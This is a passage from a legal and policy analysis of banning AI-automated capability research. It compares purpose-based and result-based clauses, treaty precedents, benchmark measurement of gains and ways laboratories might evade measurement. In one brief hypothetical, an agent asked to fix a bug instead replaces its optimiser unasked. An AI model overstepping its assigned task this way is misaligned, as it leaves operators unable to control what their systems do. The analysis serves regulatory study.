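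In AI research, the result of a dominant-purpose test would also depend on how a court divides up the work. A laboratory could put a small capability project inside a large safety programme and point to the programme's overall aim. To avoid ranking the aims, a court could consider whether the laboratory would have run the same experiments, on the same scale, without any hope of a capability gain. If 200 GPU-hours were enough for the safety tests and the agent used 20,000, the safety tests do not account for the other 99 percent. The court would still be judging a hypothetical situation, but engineers can give evidence about it.

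### Improvements that nobody asked for

An agent may also improve a system when its operator wanted something else. If an engineer asks it to fix a bug and it replaces the optimiser with a better one, clause P does not apply, because the agent is not a legal person and the engineer had no such aim. This is true even if the agent describes the improvement as its goal. That description is at most evidence of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

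The engineer's position changes once they notice the gain. If they let the agent continue because they like it, they now have the forbidden purpose. If they stop the agent but copy the new optimiser into the company's main training code by hand, they may be outside the clause again, since they are no longer using an AI system in research. A drafter could close this gap by adding a separate offence of applying an improvement after learning where it came from. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the change was an improvement, which requires the measurements that clause P otherwise makes unnecessary.

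Vague instructions are a more serious problem. An executive might tell an agent to "make our systems run better" and suspect that it will look for new training methods. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge under the Code, but clause P requires purpose. The executive might be guilty under a ban that covered recklessness, but probably not under clause P. As agents become able to exercise more judgement, their operators need to specify less, which leaves weaker evidence of purpose.

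### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The most important precedent for a purpose-based ban is the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Most of what these treaties restrict also has peaceful uses. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the deadliest substances known, and doctors inject tiny amounts of it to treat muscle spasms. The treaties therefore make the same substance lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

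Article I of the biological convention (as reprinted by National Academies Press) bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". Article II of the chemical convention (as published by the OPCW, which implements it) counts toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Chemicals intended for permitted purposes must still be of types and in quantities consistent with those purposes.

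The difference in wording matters for AI because "intended for" refers to somebody's aim, whereas "no justification for" can be judged from outside. Vaccine research can justify a state's holding a few grams of anthrax bacteria but not several tonnes, whatever its officials say they intended. Both treaties refer to quantities, which makes it possible to test the stated purpose against the scale of the activity, as the comparison of GPU-hours above does.

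The criterion also covers substances that nobody has listed. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the chemical convention's schedules did not yet include that family of chemicals, but the agent was still a chemical weapon because of its purpose. A purpose-based ban on AI research would similarly cover a training method that nobody had thought of when the treaty was signed, while a list of forbidden topics would need an update.

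National courts have had to decide how far such a broad definition extends. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the chemical convention, since her purpose was plainly not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to treat a local assault as chemical warfare. Clause P has no lower limit on scale either, so it covers a student who uses an agent to tune a toy model as clearly as it covers a leading laboratory.

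The conventions bind states, which must pass their own criminal laws. A draft treaty would also make individuals liable under international law for developing, producing or using such weapons, according to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*. In the United States, possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence. Since 2001, it has also been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent if no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies its type or quantity. For this lesser offence, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted a weapon.

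### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it for almost two decades. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) examines why the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large weapons programme around new biotechnologies. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medicines. The cover was plausible because the fermenters, freeze-dryers and microbiologists needed for vaccines are also useful for weapons.

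Western governments learned most of what they knew about the aims of this work from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In May 1990, the American and British governments protested to Moscow. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected too, took the written Soviet denial to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that the defectors described only the ostensibly civilian side of the programme, while the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy.

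States can also misread each other's purposes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the US government ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas believe this may have strengthened the Soviet conviction that the US programme had never stopped, and so encouraged the Soviet one. They describe the present situation in Russia as "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because nobody outside knows what happens in the Ministry of Defence's facilities.

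Any honest reading of Article I covered the Soviet programme, so the case does not show that the definition was wrong. The convention had no inspectorate to look for the programme, and defining the ban by purpose made that absence more damaging, because the visible facts, such as a building full of fermenters, fitted both a lawful and an unlawful explanation. A data centre full of AI agents would present the same difficulty.

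### The dispute over American biodefence

In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects that the government considered defensive. Under Project Clear Vision, the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without a live agent to learn how well it worked. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate a genetically modified Russian strain of anthrax and test the American vaccine against it.

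The bomblet caused the most trouble because the second part of Article I prohibits weapons and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war, with no exception for protective work. The government's defenders emphasised that the builders' purpose was protective. Critics replied that a bomblet is designed for hostile use whoever builds it, and that the US government would hardly have accepted the same explanation from another country.

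The United States had itself taken a fairly strict view when Switzerland reserved the right to decide which equipment the convention covered. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the ICRC (the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war), recounts that the Americans objected to states making such decisions unilaterally. They considered an item prohibited if its design showed that it could have no use other than the prohibited one, or if somebody intended it to be capable of that use. The ICRC observed that few items would meet these criteria. A replica bomblet arguably meets the second, since a test of how well it spreads germs is informative only if it can spread them.

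AI safety researchers would face almost the same question. Suppose a team builds an agent that improves its own training, to test whether human supervisors can control it. The team's ultimate aim is safety, but the experiment works only if the agent becomes more capable. Raising capability is therefore a means to that aim, which makes it one of the team's purposes under the Code's definition. Without an exception, clause P would ban some of the research most relevant to the danger it addresses.

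### New labels for old research

A laboratory that wanted to continue banned research would first try to describe it differently. Calling the work "efficiency" would help little if the statute counts a reduction in the computing needed for a given performance as a capability gain, because the laboratory would then be admitting the forbidden aim. "Product engineering" is a more useful label, because a laboratory can say that it is improving a coding assistant for its customers and then use the assistant to write its next training program. Clause P would ban much of the software industry's ordinary work if it covered every improvement to a product's abilities, but an exemption for products would also exempt the tools that laboratories use for automated research.

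Evaluation is probably the best cover for banned research, because an honest test can be identical to it. In Anthropic's standard test, a new model has to make AI training code run faster, so the test produces faster training code. Clause P permits the test because the company runs it to measure the model. Later use of the code is a separate question, and an inspector who arrived during the test could not tell from the experiment itself whether the company would use it.

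Companies can also keep their aims out of the record by giving instructions orally, setting neutral numerical targets and telling staff not to speculate in writing about how a result might be used. Prosecutors would then depend on witnesses and on the experiments themselves. The Soviet experience suggests that witnesses eventually come forward, though there it took more than a decade.

The safety label deserves the most attention, since almost every proposed ban would need to leave room for safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes three ways in which capability research already gets labelled as safety research. People assume that work is relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it, companies use safety scores for public relations, and researchers frame their projects to suit funders. None of this requires anyone to lie, and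 a researcher who sincerely but wrongly regards a capability project as safety work may not have the purpose that clause P requires. A ban with prison terms would give researchers a much stronger incentive to label their work as safety research.

### How closely safety and capability are connected

Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they arranged them in a matrix *B*, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by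 these weights:

capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the more capable models are consistently less safe by that measure.

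| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
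| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability, so a company could improve its score on them by training a larger model. Even for a single property, the correlation with capability can depend on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

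These figures are useful to a prosecutor, but they show only that more capable models tend to score better on some safety tests, not that safety research raises capability. Commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' online summary of the study, a reader objected that newer models may be both more capable and safer because developers had applied more safety techniques to them. The reader added that somebody could artificially lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point.

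Later work supports the reader's caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models' ability to recognise the harmless records correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among twenty. If a statute exempted research on safety properties with a low correlation, the exemption could therefore depend on which models the regulator tested. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together. It found that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerabilities by more than general progress would predict, so at least some safety work is distinct from capability research.

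There is also evidence that safety work can raise capability. In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow their users' intentions, and this made them far more useful. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that solving alignment problems could raise capability indirectly, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. Anthropic's recent conduct fits this argument. According to Common Dreams, Amodei said that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Safety work during those weeks also prepares for a more powerful model.

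### Wide and narrow exceptions

A wide carve-out might permit "research intended to make AI systems safer". It would protect the team that tests whether supervisors can control a self-improving agent, along with kinds of safety research that nobody has invented yet. It would also allow training on human preferences, better reasoning for AI supervisors and most work on reliability, all of which can produce more capable models. The word "safer" is also open to dispute. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

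A narrow carve-out would list permitted topics, such as resistance to jailbreaks, the removal of knowledge about weapons, and tests for dangerous abilities. Inspectors could apply the list more easily, and it would exclude most of the doubtful cases. But a laboratory could still run Anthropic's speed test and keep the resulting code, unless the carve-out also banned using the results in other models. The list would also exclude valuable research. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models become more capable, and to expect the others to shrink. A ban that stopped capability from rising would undermine that advice, because truthfulness and similar properties would no longer improve as a by-product. A narrow carve-out might then forbid researchers from using AI to improve them directly.

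A ban with no exception would be simpler but could leave existing models less safe. The Standard reports that the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the new department had its rules in place. Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a model that had started to help users make weapons, a repair that clause P would allow.

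To reduce the risk of a wide carve-out, a drafter could borrow from the weapons conventions and require the type and scale of the research to be consistent with its stated safety purpose. A laboratory could then run a self-improving agent on a small model but would have to explain why it needed its largest one. This would catch crude relabelling but would do little about research that is necessary for safety and also makes the next model stronger.

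### Thought, speech and fair warning

Under clause P, two people can run the same experiment and only one of them commits a crime, because they hoped for different results. Criminal law often makes such distinctions. Entering a building without permission is a minor offence in many places, but doing so in order to steal is burglary. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's words as evidence of motive or intent. Clause P also requires an act, the use of an AI system in research, so it does not punish thought alone.

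The objection about speech is harder to dismiss, because research consists largely of writing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still regulate what people do with code, and a court would probably treat running an agent for two days as conduct. Clause P leaves people free to publish, teach and do mathematics by hand, whereas the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would stop them from teaching or publishing Banned Research.

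A purpose requirement also protects people who break a vague rule by accident. Few programmers could say in advance which changes to a training script will raise capability, but they generally know whether they are trying to raise it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a town's licensing rule for shops that sold pipes and other items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court noted that a requirement of intent can make a vague law fairer, because it gives people better notice of what is forbidden. A student whose agent finds a better optimiser by accident would not break clause P, and neither would a scientist who only wants to understand why neural networks learn. The drawback of protecting free inquiry in this way is that the scientist's discovery could still raise capability more than any deliberate attempt.

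Enforcement could nevertheless discourage free speech. If a researcher has written essays in favour of building superintelligence as soon as possible, a prosecutor will want to read them to the jury. A colleague who runs the same experiment but has never published an opinion would be safer. American law offers some protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992) that prosecutors may not use a defendant's abstract beliefs when they are irrelevant to the issue in the case. An essay about the future of AI is weak evidence of why its author started a particular run. The researcher's instructions to the agent about what to optimise are much better evidence, and prosecutors can use them without bringing up the researcher's political opinions.

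## What must be proved when the ban turns on results?

Under clause O, a prosecutor has to prove that AI capability rose by more than the stated limit and that an AI system's activity caused the rise. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove the researcher's purpose, so would have no reason to read the researcher's essays to the jury. Relabelling capability research as safety research doesn't avoid the ban, because the label doesn't change the measurement. Clause O also counts improvements that an agent makes by accident while fixing a bug, which clause P misses.

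The drawback is that every trial becomes an argument about measurement. Miotti's definition of "algorithmic improvement" has the same structure as clause O but omits the hardest part, which is the amount.

### How to measure a gain

Training efficiency gives the simplest measure. Let G be the computing that the old method needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing that the new method needs to reach the same score:

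G = C(old) / C(new)

If the old method needs 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the laboratory's method three months later needs only 0.7 × 10²⁴, then G = 1.0 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43. A value of 1 means no change. The ratio can also be calculated for a model that takes the same amount of computing to train but scores higher, if somebody can estimate how much computing the old method would have needed to reach the new score.

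The drafter has to specify the score, because G depends on it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that estimates of the pace of progress can differ about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or difficult score. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more computing, so later methods don't look much better. Without a specified score, a defendant would argue for an easy one and a prosecutor for a difficult one.

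G can also depend on the size of the training run. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the factor exceeds 20,000, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. Under a limit of 10, the Transformer would have been legal if tested at 10¹⁵ operations but illegal if tested at 3 × 10¹⁶.

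G also depends on which computing counts. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the computing to train. If only the small model's training counts, G is about 33. If the large model's training counts too, the total is 103 percent of the original and there is no gain.

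Even with these choices settled, somebody has to find out how much computation the old method needs. The reliable way is to train a model with it at full scale, which in the example means a control run of 10²⁴ operations. That run would be expensive and as large as the biggest one that MIRI's agreement would allow. Extrapolating from small runs is cheaper, but expert witnesses can disagree about the shape of the curve.

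A regulator could combine many benchmarks to avoid depending on one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their work was a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind, which paid for it. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

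score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores put all the models on one scale, on which the leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year. To separate better methods from more computing, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

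C = k · ln F + b

Here F is the training compute, k measures how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of G = exp(Δb / k).

They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models at 0.12 to 0.20, averaging 0.168. At that average, a G of 1.43 corresponds to a Δb of only 0.06 units, while the ten best models in their data lie within about 0.2 units of one another. The same 0.06 units would give a G of 1.35 with the highest k and 1.65 with the lowest. Such an index is useful for following an industry over several years, but it is too coarse to prove that one laboratory exceeded a limit of 1.10 in one quarter.

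### Subtracting the general trend

Laboratories improved their methods long before they had AI agents, so a G of 1.43 does not prove that an AI system caused any of the gain. The agent's contribution can be estimated by dividing out the industry trend. If the computing needed for a given score falls threefold each year across the industry, the trend accounts for a factor of 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32 over three months. That leaves 1.43 / 1.32 ≈ 1.09 for the agent, just under a limit of 1.10. Karpathy's toy experiment might exceed that limit, because its 11 percent speed-up took two days, too short a time for the trend to explain much of it.

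The verdict depends almost entirely on the trend, which nobody knows precisely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main stage of training. Newer work by Ho and colleagues has a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending mostly on k. Epoch AI lists published estimates whose error ranges together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The newsletter's author guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and says the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data, and an overall guess of 20-fold.

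The table applies these figures to the same measured gain of 1.43.

| Assumed fall in computing needed per year | Expected in three months | Left to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the range in Epoch AI's newsletter) | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.57 | 0.91 |
| 10× (best guess in the newsletter) | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| 20× (MIRI's overall guess) | 2.11 | 0.68 |

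The laboratory is clearly guilty if the field improves twofold a year. But if the field's rate is above about 4.2-fold, the laboratory improved more slowly than the field, and there is no excess improvement to attribute to it. A defence lawyer could raise a reasonable doubt by calling just one of these researchers as a witness.

MIRI's figure differs slightly from the others. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum computing needed to reach a given score has fallen since the first model reached it. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that the capability is possible, may have heard how the leader achieved it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. A fair trend for a frontier laboratory might therefore be lower than for a company that is catching up, and a court would have to decide which kind of company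 the defendant is.

A commenter on the post thought the method was unreliable because its results for different scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. He also attributed the high average to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the post's author repeated the analysis without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew his objection about the two models but still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. By the end of the exchange, both expected the computing needed for one particular score to fall by roughly a factor of ten or more over the following year.

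Dividing by the trend has a more serious flaw, because the trend now includes the work of AI systems. If every laboratory automated half its research and the whole industry sped up, each would look normal compared with the others. A drafter could use the trend from before automation, but that baseline becomes less informative each year. Epoch's newsletter suggests that much past progress came from better data and from a few inventions that help more at larger scales, and nobody knows whether those sources would have kept producing progress at the same rate without AI.

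A prosecutor with access to the laboratory's code can get better evidence than a trend. Engineers could remove only the agent's changes from the new training method and train again. The difference in results would show how much those changes contributed on that scale. It would not show whether the company's staff would have found the changes themselves, and it is harder to interpret when people and agents revise each other's work. The statute would therefore have to specify whether an AI system causes a gain whenever it finds an improvement, or only when nobody would have found it otherwise.

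### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

At least one company already tries to measure and attribute such gains. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties stronger safeguards to certain levels of capability. A model reaches the level for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

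The second route resembles clause O. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capability. It compares this rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without a significant contribution from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research rather than to more staff, more computing or generally higher productivity.

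Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so the combined growth is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold, not 18-fold, because two normal years multiply to 9 × 9. With computing held constant and a trend of threefold growth a year, a doubled pace would mean a G of 1.32², or about 1.73, in three months. The laboratory with a G of 1.43 would be far from this threshold, at about 1.3 times the normal pace.

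An earlier version of the policy, quoted in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, used a test based on the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. A legislator might prefer that wording because outsiders can check a historical average more easily than a company's expectations.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. The company found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and said the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly the senior ones. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which was above the historical trend but about the same as the score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further acceleration in this result but called the evidence inconclusive. It also found from internal measures that AI was speeding up the work meaningfully, mostly in engineering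 and less in research judgement.

Anthropic publishes few of these internal measures, for competitive reasons, so nobody outside the company can repeat the assessment. It based an earlier finding on even weaker evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* that Anthropic judged the research ability of Claude Opus 4.6 primarily from a survey of 16 employees. A company may reasonably use such evidence to decide on its own precautions, but under clause O, the company suspected of a breach would also be the only source of evidence about it.

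Anthropic's later statement that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development does not settle the matter either, because a share of the work does not measure the result. If that figure is a share of working time, the AI-led part takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, the research and development would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time and human attention.

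An outside regulator could look for acceleration in published benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this in simulations, where it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But on average, it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation. Applied to real models, the method found that progress was 1.95 times as fast from April 2024 as before, but it doesn't show whether automated research caused the change.

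### The gain exists before the breach

A laboratory breaks clause O only once the improvement exists. The authorities can then fine the company and delete the model, but its engineers will still know how they trained it. A better training method may be a page of code, or an idea that someone can explain in a short conversation. If the company has released a model, competitors also know that the improvement is possible. The new method may also have produced a better research agent, which has started on the next improvement while inspectors are still measuring the first.

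Legislators usually deal with late results by punishing attempts. Under the Model Penal Code, a person can be guilty of attempting to cause a result if they act with the purpose of causing it or the belief that their conduct will cause it. Adding attempts to clause O would let the authorities step in early, but it would also require an inquiry into the defendant's state of mind, which clause O was supposed to avoid.

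*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against proposals that define AGI as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a law that defines an offence by its outcome cannot act until that outcome has occurred, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The lawyer would instead prohibit specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or to deceive systematically, with strict liability and precise thresholds. Vague wording would invite companies to treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while achieving most of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer accepts that "80% avoided" might be tolerable for taxes, but not for the risk of extinction.

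The post supports strict liability with three examples from existing law, and not all of them fit. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security before anyone has stolen data. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable even if it took every care, but only once a defect has caused damage, so this is liability for results, like clause O. Under American export control, the authorities can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

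The objection about timing is also weaker against clause O than against a ban on causing extinction, because a capability gain is both a result of research and a precursor of dangerous systems. A training method that needs 30 percent less computing is not a catastrophe, and a regulator that detects it late still has time to prevent the next one. The lawyer's objection becomes strong again if a single gain is large enough to produce a dangerous system, or if gains come faster than a regulator can measure them. A low limit reduces the first danger but makes the second worse, because there are more gains to measure.

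### Gains that a laboratory should expect

A drafter who wants a results-based ban to apply earlier could prohibit activity that is *reasonably anticipated* to raise capability by more than the limit. The prosecutor would have to prove that a competent researcher would have expected such an increase at the time, regardless of what the defendant hoped for or what actually happened. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" already partly reflects this approach.

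The US government has used the same idea for gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or other pathogens more dangerous to study them. In October 2014, it paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the researchers should have expected the tests to have that effect. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a case-by-case review that used the same phrase.

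A broader policy of May 2024 defined a result as reasonably anticipated if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, though a result they consider possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Under this standard, an AI laboratory's earlier results would be important evidence. If three of its last twenty agent runs produced a gain above the limit, the chance for the next similar run is around 15 percent. That is surely non-trivial, although a court that required the gain to be more likely than not would acquit.

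In May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump partly replaced this approach with an executive order. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers activities that "seek or achieve" certain harmful outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. "Seek" is purpose-based and "achieve" is output-based, so a project can fall under the order either way. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

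A dispute about coronavirus research shows how much can depend on what researchers should have expected. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the NIH accepted that the planned experiments fell outside the funding pause, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH said in 2021 that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, that this was unexpected, and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in an annual report. Some critics thought the researchers should have anticipated it.

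The condition is a useful model for AI because it works even if the forecast is wrong. A statute could let a laboratory run an agent if a large gain seems unlikely, but require the laboratory to stop and report once G passes, say, 1.05. Failing to stop would be a separate offence, and much easier to prove than what the laboratory had expected.

The precedent has limits. The American policies worked mainly through federal funding, and the usual sanction was losing it, so prosecutors did not have to prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, what experts would have anticipated. Virologists also had decades of experience with some of the pathogens, while a new AI agent may have no record at all. The standard should be what a competent laboratory would have found out, because a test based on what the particular laboratory knew would reward companies for not studying their agents.

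### Explosions without a purpose

Nuclear test treaties went from making exceptions for peaceful purposes to banning a physical event. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. Both superpowers had programmes to use nuclear explosions for excavation and gas production, and the Soviet Union had put out burning gas wells with them, so India's explanation was somewhat plausible. But any nuclear device powerful enough to dig a canal could also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who led the Indian project, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

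The superpowers had to deal with this ambiguity in their own agreements. In July 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Without that second agreement, either side could have tested a larger warhead and called the test engineering. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to any individual peaceful explosion, so the declared purpose no longer affected how large a single explosion could be.

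The 1976 treaty also has a rule against splitting a large explosion into smaller ones. It treats explosions as a group if they follow one another within five seconds and their sites lie within 40 kilometres of each other. A group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion separately, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever its purpose, so a state could no longer defend a test by calling it peaceful. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but accepted a provision that lets a later conference reconsider the matter by consensus. The treaty has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

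A ban that doesn't depend on purpose still has to define the prohibited result. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction but allows plutonium experiments that stay below that point. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium according to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Foreign seismographs may not detect an experiment with a yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT.

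A numerical limit causes a different kind of dispute. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Its estimates relied partly on experience from the American test site in Nevada, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site carries seismic waves more efficiently, so a smaller explosion there produced the same signal. The conversion from signal to yield played the same role as k does in converting a capability score to G. Scientists from the two countries eventually measured explosions at each other's sites to improve the calibration.

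Clause O would have both problems. A limit of zero would ban every measurable improvement and many that nobody could measure, while a limit of 1.10 would lead to arguments about calibration. Inspectors would also lack the greatest advantage of the nuclear case, because a better optimiser produces nothing like the ground tremors that make a large explosion detectable from other continents.

### How to avoid a measured gain

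The easiest way for a laboratory to prevent proof of a gain is to avoid measuring performance. If it keeps no record of how its old method performed, nobody can calculate G without rebuilding that method. A legislature could require laboratories to test their methods at fixed intervals and preserve the old code. It could also make failure to do so an offence, so that the prosecutor would not have to prove a gain the laboratory had deliberately left unrecorded.

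Delaying the tests is almost as effective, because uncertainty about the general trend grows with the interval between measurements. If the true trend lies somewhere between twofold and sixfold a year, it accounts for a factor of 1.19 to 1.57 over three months and 2 to 6 over a year. An agent's contribution of a factor of 1.20 would be hard to detect over three months and almost impossible to detect over a year. Frequent tests reduce this uncertainty, but each covers a smaller gain, which may be indistinguishable from random variation between training runs.

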